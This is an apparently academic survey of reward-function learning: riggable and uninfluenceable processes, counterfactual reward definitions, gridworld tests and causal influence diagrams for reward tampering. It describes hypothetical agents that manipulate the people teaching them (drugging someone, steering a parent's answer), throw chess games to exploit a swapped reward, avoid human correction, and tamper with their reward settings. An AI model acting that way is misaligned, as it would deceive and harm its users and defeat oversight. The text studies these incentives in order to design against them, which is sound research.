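Even without extra knowledge, an agent can exploit an unriggable process. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a forum post from 2017, describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random. The two possible reward functions are equally likely either way, so a process that accepts both methods is unriggable. If each reward function gives a reward of 10 to an agent that pursues it and 0 to an agent that pursues the other, an agent that stays undecided can expect 5. One that picks at random and accepts the result can expect 10, as much as if it had waited for the human, so picking at random is the better plan when the human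 is slow to answer.

The chess example in the 2020 paper is worse, because the agent ends up doing the reverse of what its designers wanted. A coin toss determines whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function normally favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Either way, its reward function is equally likely to favour white or black, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent makes the swap, its reward function always favours its opponent. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries to win, and can always lose on purpose. Ignoring draws, its average reward is 0.6 if it leaves the reward functions alone and 1 if it swaps them and loses on purpose, so it chooses to swap and lose.

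Unriggability fixes how often each reward function comes up, but not the circumstances in which the agent has to pursue it. The agent that built an arm to press its own shutdown button when a coin landed tails exploited a similar gap. Uninfluenceability closes the gap here. If the coin will land heads whatever the agent does, η must assign that world the same reward function whether or not the agent swaps.

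### Accepting less on every reward function

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Armstrong and colleagues show this by changing one detail in the case where the child knows its parents disagree, so that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1, whichever career follows. Asking the mother is then worth 9 to a banker and 0 to a doctor, while asking the father is worth 10 to a banker and 1 to a doctor, so asking the father is better for both careers. But the child asks the mother, because it then becomes a banker and gets 9, whereas if it asked the father it would become a doctor and get 1.

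An agent "sacrifices reward with certainty" when it chooses a policy even though another is guaranteed to do better according to every candidate reward function.

A commenter on an earlier forum post about this problem, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, gave a more disturbing version. An agent can give someone heroin or first ask whether they want it. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and adopts a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it adopts one that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking. Asking scores higher under both functions, but the agent gives the heroin because it gets a reward of 5 for doing so and would get only 1 for asking.

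The commenter proposed that the agent should choose its actions using its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only after acting. The reply was that this estimate depends on the agent's actions. If such an agent can foresee its own updates, it also has the same reason to avoid feedback as the best-guess delivery robot.

*Reward function learning* describes a household robot that wastes effort in a different way. A lever determines whether its job is cooking or washing. The robot cooks two pizzas, then pushes the lever to "cooking", which only makes the pizzas count toward its reward. Cooking the pizzas without pushing the lever would have scored higher under either reward function. The robot also can't use ordinary Q-learning, because the reward for cooking depends on something it does later. With an unriggable learning process it can, because its current estimate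 of the reward function is already the average of what it will later conclude.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Suppose policy A is certain to beat policy B under every candidate reward function. Each candidate then has a threshold that every outcome of A exceeds and every outcome of B falls below. For a weighted average of reward functions, the threshold is the same weighted average of their thresholds. If the process is unriggable, A and B lead to the same average reward function and so to the same average threshold. A's expected reward is above that threshold and B's is below it, so the agent never prefers B. This argument doesn't apply to the child, who can change the threshold. It could be 9.5 for the banker function and 0.5 for the doctor function. A score of 9 under the banker function is then below its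 threshold, but still far higher than a score of 1 under the doctor function, which is above its threshold.

They also prove a converse. A learning process is riggable if and only if designers could make its best policy sacrifice reward with certainty by replacing its candidate reward functions with others in a way that preserves weighted averages. The 1-point penalty for asking the mother is one such replacement. Not every riggable agent sacrifices reward with certainty, but each would under some other set of reward functions.

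### When unriggable amounts to uninfluenceable

The child with independent parents and the chess player show that a process can be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with its own set of environments and its own prior. This second process predicts the same observations after every action and gives the same average reward function after every history, so the agent's best policy is the same. The set of *all* deterministic environments is always large enough. A deterministic environment is a complete list of what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions.

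For the child with independent parents, the original four environments are enough, but the reward functions become strange. Write B for the banker function and D for the doctor function. The new rule η′ picks

- 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker"
- 0.5B + 0.5D if they would disagree
- 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say "doctor".

If the mother says "banker", the first two cases are equally likely, and their average is B. If the father says "doctor", the last two are equally likely, and their average is D. The child therefore acts as before, although its rewards now depend on facts it can't change. The drawback is that in a family of bankers, the child's reward function penalizes success as a doctor.

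The restriction to deterministic environments loses no generality. Armstrong (2018) proves in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* that a random environment can be replaced by one where all the uncertainty is about the starting state, for any finite number of steps. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.) For an environment with five states, the general construction produces 488,281,250 states, although eight would be enough.

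The equivalence theorem is less reassuring than it seems when applied to the chess game, because behaviour that looked like manipulation can be redescribed as sensible planning for a fixed goal. The redescription uses two equally likely worlds. In one, white should win, and the coin lands heads if the agent leaves its reward functions alone and tails if it swaps them. In the other, black should win, and the coin results are reversed. An agent in these worlds sees the same things with the same probabilities as the original chess player and ends up with the same reward functions, but now a fact it can't influence determines its goal. It still swaps, because swapping guarantees that it plays the side it wants to lose.

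A single agent can't tell the ordinary game from the substitute because it sees only one toss. Two agents sharing a world could if one swapped and the other didn't, because they would see the coin land the same way in the ordinary game and opposite ways in the substitute. Armstrong calls environments counterfactually equivalent if they pass this stricter test, and the 2017 definition of "uninfluenceable" allows only substitutes that pass it. The chess player's process is still influenceable by that definition, which is a more useful result for people affected by the player's actions.

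### Asking the infant

Even a process that is uninfluenceable by the stricter definition can teach the wrong thing. In *Reward function learning*, the household robot no longer has a lever. An adult in one room has a view on whether the robot should cook or wash, and an infant in another room will answer at random. If the robot accepts the first answer it gets, its learning process is unriggable but influenceable, as it was for the child with independent parents. By its own standard, the robot loses nothing by choosing to ask the infant because the infant is closer.

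The designers can repair this by defining the right reward function as whatever the adult would say, which makes the learning process uninfluenceable, and the robot goes to ask the adult. But defining it as whatever the infant would say makes the process uninfluenceable too, because the robot can't change the infant's answer either. The same is true of "the opposite of what the adult wants", and of a process that never learns anything. Uninfluenceability guarantees that anything the robot learns about is outside its control, but the designers still have to choose what it should learn about.

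This requirement is also hard to satisfy with real people. The post warns that human feedback generally makes a process riggable, because the agent's actions affect what people say, and it suggests that some rigging may be worth accepting for other benefits. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is awkward because the field took up value learning partly so that people could correct machines as they went along.

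One commenter on the post proposed splitting the system so that learning values and acting would be "non-overlapping magisteria". The part that tracks people's values would not predict how the system's actions change the answers people give. Armstrong replied that an update rule with a prior over preferences is just another learning process, and that he saw no reason this one would be uninfluenceable.

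### Would a Bayesian agent manipulate its teacher?

These results leave open how often a sensible design would be riggable. Armstrong and Christiano disagreed about this. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, predicted that machines in assistance games would manipulate the people they learn from. He expected designers to leave concepts such as "bias" and "bounded rationality" partly undefined, and the machine to define them in whatever way made its goal easiest to achieve. Christiano replied that a fixed preference leaves nothing to manipulate. His argument assumes that the machine's estimate of that preference is a martingale.

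Christiano argued that this holds even if the machine's model of people is wrong. Suppose the model assumes that people who say they like death really do, and the machine could make someone say it. If the machine treats the forced statement as evidence, it must not be accounting for its own role in producing the statement. But a machine that doesn't account for its effect on what people say has no reason to force them to say anything. Christiano could not devise a machine that would both force the statement and treat it as evidence: "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

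Jessica Taylor gave a numerical example in which a machine thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and the machine believes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they are drugged. The machine doesn't give the heroin, because doing so has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and it would learn just as much by asking the person without giving the drug. It also expects, wrongly, that someone it had drugged would probably still say no.

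Taylor then tried to reconstruct a machine that would behave as Armstrong feared, and found that the machine would need two conflicting models, one to predict what people will say and another to interpret it. Suppose the first correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it. The second still treats what people say as 80% reliable, so it calculates a 73% chance that the person likes heroin. Giving the drug now has an expected value of about 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 = 2.3, so the machine gives it. Taylor knew of nobody who had recommended such a design, and Christiano saw no reason to build two models when one would do.

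Armstrong answered that he had in mind a different machine, one that assumes people always act in their own best interests. It correctly predicts that a person will refuse heroin if left alone but will want more after being forced to take it. Both behaviors fit a single reward function in which the person likes heroin if X happens, where X is some minor event that occurs only when the machine forces the drug on them. The machine therefore gives the person heroin, even though its beliefs are consistent and the preference it attributes to them never changes.

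This machine is wrong about what the person wants, but by Christiano's standard it isn't manipulating the evidence, because nothing it does shifts its expected estimate of their preferences. The distinction may not matter to the person being injected, but it should matter to a designer, because removing the machine's influence over the evidence would prevent rigging but wouldn't correct a bad theory of human behaviour.

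The argument resumed in 2020, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a point close to Taylor's. Shah described a system with a controller that acts and an estimator that infers what people want. The controller can trick the estimator only if the estimator is badly calibrated or the controller has information that the estimator lacks. A single Bayesian agent can't trick itself in this way. Any design that separates gathering from acting creates the opportunity, because the two modules can hold different information and the acting agent can exploit the difference.

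Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that both parts could know the same facts about heroin and still agree on a reward function that favours forcing it on people. Designers can't just ban reward functions with conditions attached, because many reasonable preferences are conditional. People want food only when they are hungry. A patient may want an operation only if they consent to it, which gives a machine that knows the operation would help a reason to work on getting their consent. Designers also can't forbid every change of taste. Most people would accept a machine gently persuading someone to try strawberries, which they will come to love, but not if it did the same with heroin. Armstrong argued that the machine needs assumptions that capture this difference and can't get them from observed behaviour alone.

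By the end, Shah and Armstrong disagreed less than they had seemed to. Shah had claimed only that an optimal policy in an assistance game won't rig the learning process relative to the game's own prior, and he agreed that treating people as perfectly rational would probably be unsafe. Armstrong accepted that there is no rigging if the machine is learning about things beyond its influence. But he warned that a process can look like ordinary updating and still be riggable. His example is a machine that starts with even odds on whether people want cake or death and then updates on whatever its programmer says.

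People still disagree about whether human preferences are the kind of fact that Christiano's argument needs. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one participant thought that everyday wishes, such as having a nice time or staying in control of one's machines, probably do exist before the machine acts. But the participant thought that views about the long-term future may exist only after long reflection, so the machine would have nothing to discover at the start. Another participant objected that a person's values are already implicit in the way their brain works. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong thought that when the machine asks a person a question, both learn something and the person also forms preferences they didn't have before, and that nobody can cleanly separate these effects. He proposed to supply the missing fact by defining the right reward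 function as the one the machine would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy.

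## Learning what a separate policy would have learned, 2017 to 2020

Armstrong set out this proposal in June 2017, in a follow-up to *Uninfluenceable learning agents*. The proposal converts any learning process, however riggable, into one whose result the agent can't change. Armstrong and colleagues gave the general version in 2020 and tested it in a small simulation.

They explain the idea with an envelope. Suppose a new agent has to maximise whatever reward function somebody put in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change the past, so it can only find out what is inside. If it has to maximise whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can put in a reward function that is easy to maximise. In the third version, the agent has to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. It can still put in its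 own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there. If it can work that out early, it no longer needs the envelope.

### How the agent's actions drop out

The construction starts with any learning process P(R | h) and a fixed default policy π₀, such as one that only asks questions. For each hypothesis μ about the environment, the designers work out which histories π₀ would produce and what the learning process would conclude from them:

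P(R | η, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h).

This defines the right reward function in each possible environment. The acting agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so after its actual history h it weighs the possibilities by its current beliefs,

P*(R | h) = Σ_μ P(μ | h) · P(R | η, μ),

and maximises its expected reward under the result.

The agent's policy π doesn't appear in the first formula. It could enter the second only through P(μ | h), but it cancels there. The probability of a history is the probability of the agent's actions under π times the probability of the observations under μ. The first factor is the same for every μ, so it appears in both the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule.

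The agent's actions still affect what it sees, and asking a good question tells it more about μ than looking at a blank wall. But its belief in each hypothesis is a martingale, so the agent can choose how much it learns about its reward function but can't change its expected belief in any hypothesis.

### Asking the mother by default

In the career example, the child's reward depended only on which answer it got. Letting the child choose a career after asking shows what an answer is worth under the new definition. The child gets 10 for banking if the banker function is right, 1 for medicine if the doctor function is right, and 0 for the wrong career. The default policy is to ask the mother, so the right reward function is the one she would name.

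| What the child believes | Expected reward if it asks nobody | If it asks the mother | If it asks the father |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A child that asks nobody chooses banking and is right half the time, so it expects 5. If it asks its mother, it follows her answer and gets either 10 or 1, which averages 5.5. Her answer therefore has a value of information of 0.5.

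The father's answer now matters only as evidence about the mother's. If the parents answer independently, asking him is useless. Suppose he agrees with the mother with probability c, and he says "doctor". Medicine is then worth c and banking 10(1 − c), so asking him can change the child's choice from banking to medicine only if c is above 10/11, or about 91%.

Under the original learning process, a child could raise its expected reward from 5.5 to 10 by persuading its mother to say "banker". Under the new one, persuading her changes what she says, but not what she would have said if the child had simply asked. The child knows the forced answer beforehand and learns nothing from it, so it expects only 5, which is 0.5 less than if it had simply asked.

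### The value of information that remains

The counterfactual definition removes the value of control and leaves the value of information. Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on this when they apply the method to their concert robot. The default policy is to ask everyone for ID, which would earn −1 per customer. That loss does no harm because the robot never follows the policy. It only works out who would have had a wristband under it, which is the same as working out who is old enough to drink.

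Serving a customer who looks old enough is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point to the robot on average. If the robot knew the customer's age, it would refuse those who were too young and average 2/3. Seeing ID is therefore worth about a third of a point, and the same is true for customers who look too young. Since the penalty for asking is a whole point, the robot judges by looks. If the penalty were less than a third of a point, it would ask everybody.

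Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a general rule in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). If evidence can affect an agent's reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that evidence is to make it more informative. This is much better than having a reason to seek a particular answer, but it still gives the delivery robot a reason to provoke the user into correcting it.

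An agent that values neither control nor information needs a compensation term as well as the counterfactual definition, and Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that designers can combine the two. Under the counterfactual definition alone, the delivery robot expects a reward of 0.6 if no answer comes and 1 if one does. Suppose the designers add a corrective reward of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 when the answer arrives. The robot then expects 0.6 either way, so it has no incentive to seek the answer or avoid it, and a separate gathering module has to ask. The correction is fixed once the answer arrives, so the robot still does best by delivering to the right place.

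Effective disbelief wouldn't work here because it would give the robot a constant reward whenever an answer arrived, so the robot would have no reason to use the answer.

Compensation that covered every possible answer would remove both incentives by itself. The counterfactual definition also protects against accidental distortion. If a robot that only has compensation accidentally distorts the user's answer, the distorted answer becomes its goal, whereas under the counterfactual definition it is only poor evidence about what the user would have said.

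### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a grid four squares wide and three high. The middle row holds, from west to east, the father, the agent's starting square, an empty square and the mother. Money lies directly north of the start and a stethoscope directly south. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and only the first answer counts. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

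They compared two agents. The standard agent's reward function is the answer of the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, it keeps an even mixture of the two possible functions. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of moving east three times, which would take it to the mother and then into the wall, so its correct reward function is whatever the mother would say.

Both agents used Q-learning over 36 states, one for each combination of twelve squares and three possible beliefs about the reward function. They explored at random 10% of the time and had at most ten moves per episode. The researchers ran each setup 1,000 times and scored both agents by the mother's answer.

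| What the agent believes | Standard agent's best plan | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's best plan | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Take the money | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Take the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Ask the mother and follow her answer | 5.0 |
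| The parents agree | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but its reward function doesn't become the banker function until it has visited her, so it takes four extra moves to ask her. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions, so the agent is sacrificing reward with certainty.

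In the second case, the agent asks neither parent. Asking either one would change its reward function to the doctor function, under which it could get at most 0.7. Without asking, the money still counts for half, so it gets 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. The third case is the only one where the standard agent's process is unriggable but influenceable. The agent asks the father because he is closer, and when the parents disagree, it gets the wrong object and scores −0.3.

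The published learning curves plot each agent's estimate of its best plan against the number of training rounds. In the second and third cases, the standard agent's curve ends above the counterfactual agent's although its true score is much lower, so anyone judging the agents by these curves would choose the wrong one.

The third case also shows that the counterfactual agent may gain little by asking. If it took the money without asking, it would expect 4.9. The information from asking the mother adds 0.5, but the extra moves subtract 0.4, for a net gain of 0.1. If the penalty for each move were above 0.125, the agent would stop asking and always take the money. The small gain may partly explain why learning was slow in that case.

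These results are better evidence for the problem than for the remedy. The mother's answer defined both the true score and the counterfactual agent's goal, so that agent was bound to do at least as well. The researchers also told it what its default policy would have learned in each environment, which an agent outside the twelve-square grid would have to work out for itself.

### Choosing the default policy

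One natural default is to do nothing. This suits the envelope, where the evidence would appear whether or not the agent was running. It fails when people reveal what they want only if asked. In the gridworld, an agent that asks nobody keeps an even mixture of the two reward functions, so this default would make that mixture the right reward function in every environment. The agent would take the money every time, even if both parents would have said "doctor".

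The other choice is a policy that only asks questions. Armstrong favoured this in the comments on *Reward function learning*, where he described the default as a "pure learning agent" that learns without trying to maximise anything. The acting agent then maximises the reward function it would have learned if it had behaved as the pure learner. Armstrong admitted that the difficulty was now defining the pure learner. The mathematics works with any default, including one that asks the infant or one that bullies people into answering. In the bullying case, the acting agent would maximise whatever reward function the bullying would have produced.

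Any default also weakens people's control over the agent as events unfold. Suppose the delivery robot's default is to ask at noon, and the user would have said "home". While passing the restaurant, the robot splashes the user, who has to go back to the office for dry clothes and now wants the parcel there. Under the default policy the user would have stayed dry and still said "home", so that remains the robot's goal. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer the causal counterfactual as an alternative.

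How much the choice of default matters depends on what the agent is trying to learn. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong used this to separate narrow value learning, which concerns everyday wishes, from ambitious value learning, which concerns how the world should go in the long run. Narrow learning gives the same result under many different defaults, while ambitious learning depends much more on the details of the default the designers pick. For example, a person will probably want lunch whichever day they are asked and however politely, but their views on the far future may well depend on who guided them through the question.

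### Modelling a world that did not happen

The agent also has to predict what its default policy would have found, and it cannot check that prediction. For example, a delivery robot's default policy might be to drive past the restaurant and listen for the user's answer. One designer assumes that the answer is fixed before the robot sets off. If the robot hears "office", the default policy would have heard "office" too, so the robot goes to the office.

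Another designer treats the answer as a random event that happens when the user speaks. The first formula then averages over the possible answers and gives 60% home and 40% office, whatever the robot hears. The robot always delivers to the house, and an answer is worth 0 to it instead of 0.4. Yet both models predict the same conversations with the same probabilities.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the definition depends on the particular model of the environment. In this case, designers can avoid this problem by using Armstrong's theorem on deterministic environments to turn the user's answer into a hidden fact that the robot can discover.

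The chess game shows that this doesn't settle every case. If the default policy is to leave the reward functions alone, the construction works when the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does. An agent that swaps the reward functions and then gets white can infer that it would have had white anyway, with the reward function that favours white. It therefore gains nothing by swapping, and plays to win.

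In the substitute environment, swapping reverses the coin. If the same agent swaps there and gets white, it concludes that without the swap it would have had black and a reward function favouring black. That is its right reward function, so it loses on purpose and scores 1, as before. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so the designers have to tell it which one to assume, and the safety of the construction depends on their choice.

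Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true environment. They warn that even if the agent's estimate of the environment is wrong, the designers must use that estimate to define the counterfactual. Otherwise the agent would have two conflicting models, like the machine in Taylor's heroin example, and could again expect to gain by steering the evidence.

Long deployments make this harder. An hour after someone switches on an agent, the world is still much as it would have been without the agent. But if the agent has spent ten years changing what people do and talk about, what they say may be weak evidence of what they would have said otherwise.

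Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic method that relies less on counterfactuals. It uses the default policy only to predict what the agent would go on to learn from its actual history. After each action, it corrects the reward function by adding the average reward function expected before the action and subtracting the average expected after it.

For example, suppose a child can commit to banking or ask a parent who is equally likely to name banker or doctor, and the default is to commit. Asking would shift the average from B, the banker function, to 0.5B + 0.5D, where D is the doctor function, so the correction is 0.5B − 0.5D. A child that hears "banker" ends up with 1.5B − 0.5D, and one that hears "doctor" ends up with 0.5B + 0.5D. These average to B, so the process is unriggable, but it may still be influenceable. A child told to become a doctor also gets only half the credit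 for doing so.

### Building the split into the architecture

John Maxwell, the commenter on *Reward function learning* who proposed "non-overlapping magisteria" for learning values and acting on them, wanted to get the same protection from the structure of the software. His example was an ordinary regression. People describe states of the world and rate the utility of each, and a program learns to predict the ratings from the descriptions. The examples people supply completely determine the program's output. Maxwell compared this to Netflix, which can't base its recommendations on someone's Blockbuster rentals unless its program has Blockbuster's data. He also cited "complete mediation", the computer-security principle that every request for a protected resource must pass a check.

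Armstrong answered that this was just another learning process and might well be influenceable, partly because people form new preferences when a machine questions them. Maxwell agreed that people form new preferences this way, but said the module that learns values does not need to forecast those changes. Maxwell said the system can act on its current best guess about people's values and stay open to correction, because that guess will include their wish to be able to modify the system.

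Maxwell's system is close to the best-guess delivery robot, but it has no reason to avoid feedback if the acting part really can't foresee its own updates. It then has no reason to seek feedback either, so Maxwell used a procedure that requests the examples with the highest value of information.

Armstrong objected that such a procedure might pick questions that lead people towards terrible conclusions. Maxwell replied that if the module updates its beliefs consistently, no series of questions can raise its expected score for any outcome. Armstrong pointed out that this was his own definition of an unriggable process. Maxwell's safeguard therefore comes at least partly from the module's update rule, and programmers would have to get that rule right however they isolated the module. Maxwell thought the main challenge was to stop the system from becoming confident of something wildly wrong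 about what people want.

The rental comparison also leaves out how films affect the customer. Netflix may never see Blockbuster's records, but when someone uses both, a film from one can change what they choose on the other. An acting agent can likewise change people, and so change the examples they supply. In Maxwell's design, the agent gains nothing from this as long as it ignores future examples when planning. In Armstrong's, it gains nothing even if it predicts every future example, provided its model of the default policy is right.

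## Reading manipulation incentives from causal diagrams, 2019 to 2022

Whether an acting agent gains by interfering with a gathering module depends on which things can affect which others. Each of Armstrong's constructions needed its own proof to settle this. From 2019, researchers, many of them at DeepMind, developed a way to check a design by drawing a graph of causes and effects and looking for certain paths. Everitt, Carey and colleagues motivate this work in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* by noting that training often shapes incentives in unexpected ways.

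### What a diagram contains

In a causal influence diagram, square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its utility, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

The graph shows only what can affect what. A model also gives, for every node except the decisions, the probability of each value given the values of the nodes that point to it. Many models share the same graph, and the tests below use only the graph.

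Decision analysts had used influence diagrams since the 1980s. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, required every arrow to be causal and applied the diagrams to machine learning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used them to compare assistance games with reward modelling, another framework for learning a user's preferences.

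Everitt and colleagues use the running example of a program that recommends how many calories someone should eat. Its utility is the person's fitness, which depends on calories and physical activity. The program can't observe activity directly, but it receives a step count, which depends on activity, and an estimate of walking distance, which other software calculates from the step count alone.

### Three tests

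A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it.

**Value of information.** For a variable X that the decision doesn't affect, a graph admits value of information if and only if

- arrows lead from the decision to some utility node, and
- X has an open path to that utility node, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

A path here may follow arrows in either direction. Where one arrow follows another, or two arrows leave a common cause, the path is open unless the agent knows the node in the middle. Where two arrows point into the same node, the path is closed unless the agent knows that node or something downstream of it. For example, a burglary and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. Once you know the alarm is ringing, hearing about an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

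In the calorie example, the step count passes the test because it is connected to fitness through physical activity. The distance estimate fails because its only connection to fitness is through the step count, which the program already receives. Physical activity also passes, although the program cannot observe it.

**Value of control.** A variable X has value of control if the agent would gain by setting X as it liked. The test first removes the dotted arrows from observations that carry no value of information. The graph admits value of control for X if and only if a directed path from X to a utility node remains. The program would benefit from controlling the person's activity, which affects fitness directly. It would also benefit from controlling the step count, but only because a more informative count would lead to better recommendations. It would not benefit from controlling the distance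 estimate.

This test picks up many things that no agent can bring about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once. The paper proposed a narrower concept, which *Agent Incentives* renamed the following year.

**Instrumental control incentive.** Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but X alone behaves as if the agent had chosen a different action d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this would change the agent's expected utility for some d in some situation that can actually arise:

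E[U with X as it would be under d | what the agent sees] ≠ E[U | what the agent sees].

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who wants high test scores and decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance and attendance affects scores, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on attendance. Illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would benefit from keeping the students healthy, but putting a lecture online doesn't affect their health. Illness therefore has value of control, but the lecturer has no instrumental control incentive on it.

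The proof shows only that some model with the diagram's arrows has the incentive, which is all that "admits" means. Given a path from the decision through X to utility, Carey and colleagues build a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and every other variable is 0. The agent scores 1 by choosing 1, but would score 0 if X took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0. Another model with the same arrows may not have the incentive. In the lecturer's case, for example, attendance might make no difference to scores. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions*, Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent. Even that conclusion depends on the assumption that the diagram isn't missing any arrows, and an agent without the incentive may still change X as a side effect.

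These tests cover a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extended the value-of-information test to sequences of decisions in which the agent, at each step, still knows everything relevant that it knew before. It left control incentives over several decisions to future work. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) began to address agents that forget. Researchers often analyse one decision at a time and treat the agent's later choices as ordinary events that follow a known policy. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method that optimises each step separately, uses the control test to prove that its agent has an incentive to control its current state and rewards but not later states or rewards.

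### One delivery robot, three diagrams

The delivery robot's problem has six nodes. The *preference* is where the user wants the parcel. The *route* is the decision under analysis, and includes how the robot treats the user on the way. The *answer* is what the user says. The *destination* is the robot's later choice of where to deliver. The *outcome* is where the parcel ends up and how much energy the trip used. The last node is *utility*.

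The following arrows are the same in every version. Preference and route both point to answer, because what the user says depends on what they want and on how the robot behaves. Route and destination both point to outcome, and outcome points to utility.

**Utility computed from the answer.** Designers add arrows from answer to destination and from answer to utility. The path

route → answer → utility

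now gives the robot a possible reason to change what the user says. This reason doesn't depend on anything the robot does afterwards. It is the incentive that made a forced "home" worth 0.04 more than a free answer. The robot would also gain if the user simply preferred home delivery, because the user would then say so. But no arrow leads from route to preference, so there is no instrumental control incentive there.

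**Utility computed from the preference.** The arrow from answer to utility is replaced by one from preference to utility, and the answer now only informs the robot. One path through the answer remains:

route → answer → destination → outcome → utility.

For the robot that gained 0.4 from feedback, the graph therefore still admits an instrumental control incentive on the answer. But the path from the answer to the utility runs through the robot's later choice, so the robot gains only by making the answer more informative. The answer passes the value-of-information test for the choice of destination, because the preference is a common cause of the answer and the utility.

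If the robot is persuasive enough to change what the user wants, the designers must add an arrow from route to preference. This creates the path route → preference → utility, so the robot gains by making the user want whatever is easiest to deliver. Defining utility by the preference therefore protects what the user says from manipulation much better than it protects what the user wants.

**Utility computed from a fixed estimate.** Before the robot sets off, a gathering module turns earlier answers into an *estimate*, which points to destination and utility. The user can still shout from the restaurant, but no arrow leaves the new answer, so the robot has no reason to influence it. The new answer also has zero value of information for the robot, because its connection to utility through the preference and the earlier answers is blocked at the estimate, which the robot already knows, and its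 other connection is blocked at the route.

An arrow from route to preference changes nothing here, because the estimate is fixed before the robot chooses a route. The robot would still score higher if somebody replaced the estimate with one that was easier to satisfy, so the estimate has value of control, but the robot's choice of route can't affect it.

Adding either of two kinds of arrow to the diagram would undo this result. If the module revises the estimate after hearing the answer and the robot's utility depends on the revised estimate, the path route → answer → revised estimate → utility restores the incentive to change what the user says. If the user's remarks also reveal that a road is closed, the robot again benefits from hearing them.

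### Designs against reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues compared real proposals in the same way, using a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. At each step the agent's reward is

diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area + rock setting × rocks in the goal area.

Each setting is −1 or +1 and flips when the agent steps on its square. The intended task is to collect diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks onto the user's square, the user corrects both settings. The user's square is directly below the agent's starting position, and a wall blocks the way to the right.

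| What the agent maximises | What the best policy does in the grid | Remaining reason to affect the settings or the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reward it will actually receive | Changes both settings to +1 and collects everything | To make rewards easier to get |
| Its current reward function, taking into account that its later choices may follow another | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks | To preserve the current function |
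| Its current reward function, planning as if it will never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds | None |
| The intended reward function, learned from the user's data (direct learning) | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | To get better evidence |
| The function it would have had under a safe default policy (counterfactual reward function) | Works out that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them | To get better evidence |

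The ordinary agent is in the same position as the robot whose utility depends on the answer, because its action affects the future settings, which directly affect its reward.

Optimising the current reward function cuts that path. The agent uses its current function to score every future state it predicts, so a changed setting can't raise its score directly. An indirect path may remain, from its action to the next setting, then to its next action, and then to the states it scores. An agent that takes this path into account when planning behaves like the best-guess delivery robot and avoids the user. The path is absent if the agent plans as if it will keep acting on its current function.

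An agent that ignores future changes is the design most like the robot with a fixed estimate. It accepts correction but doesn't seek it, and it passes the user only because the user is on its route. It can also waste effort, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds.

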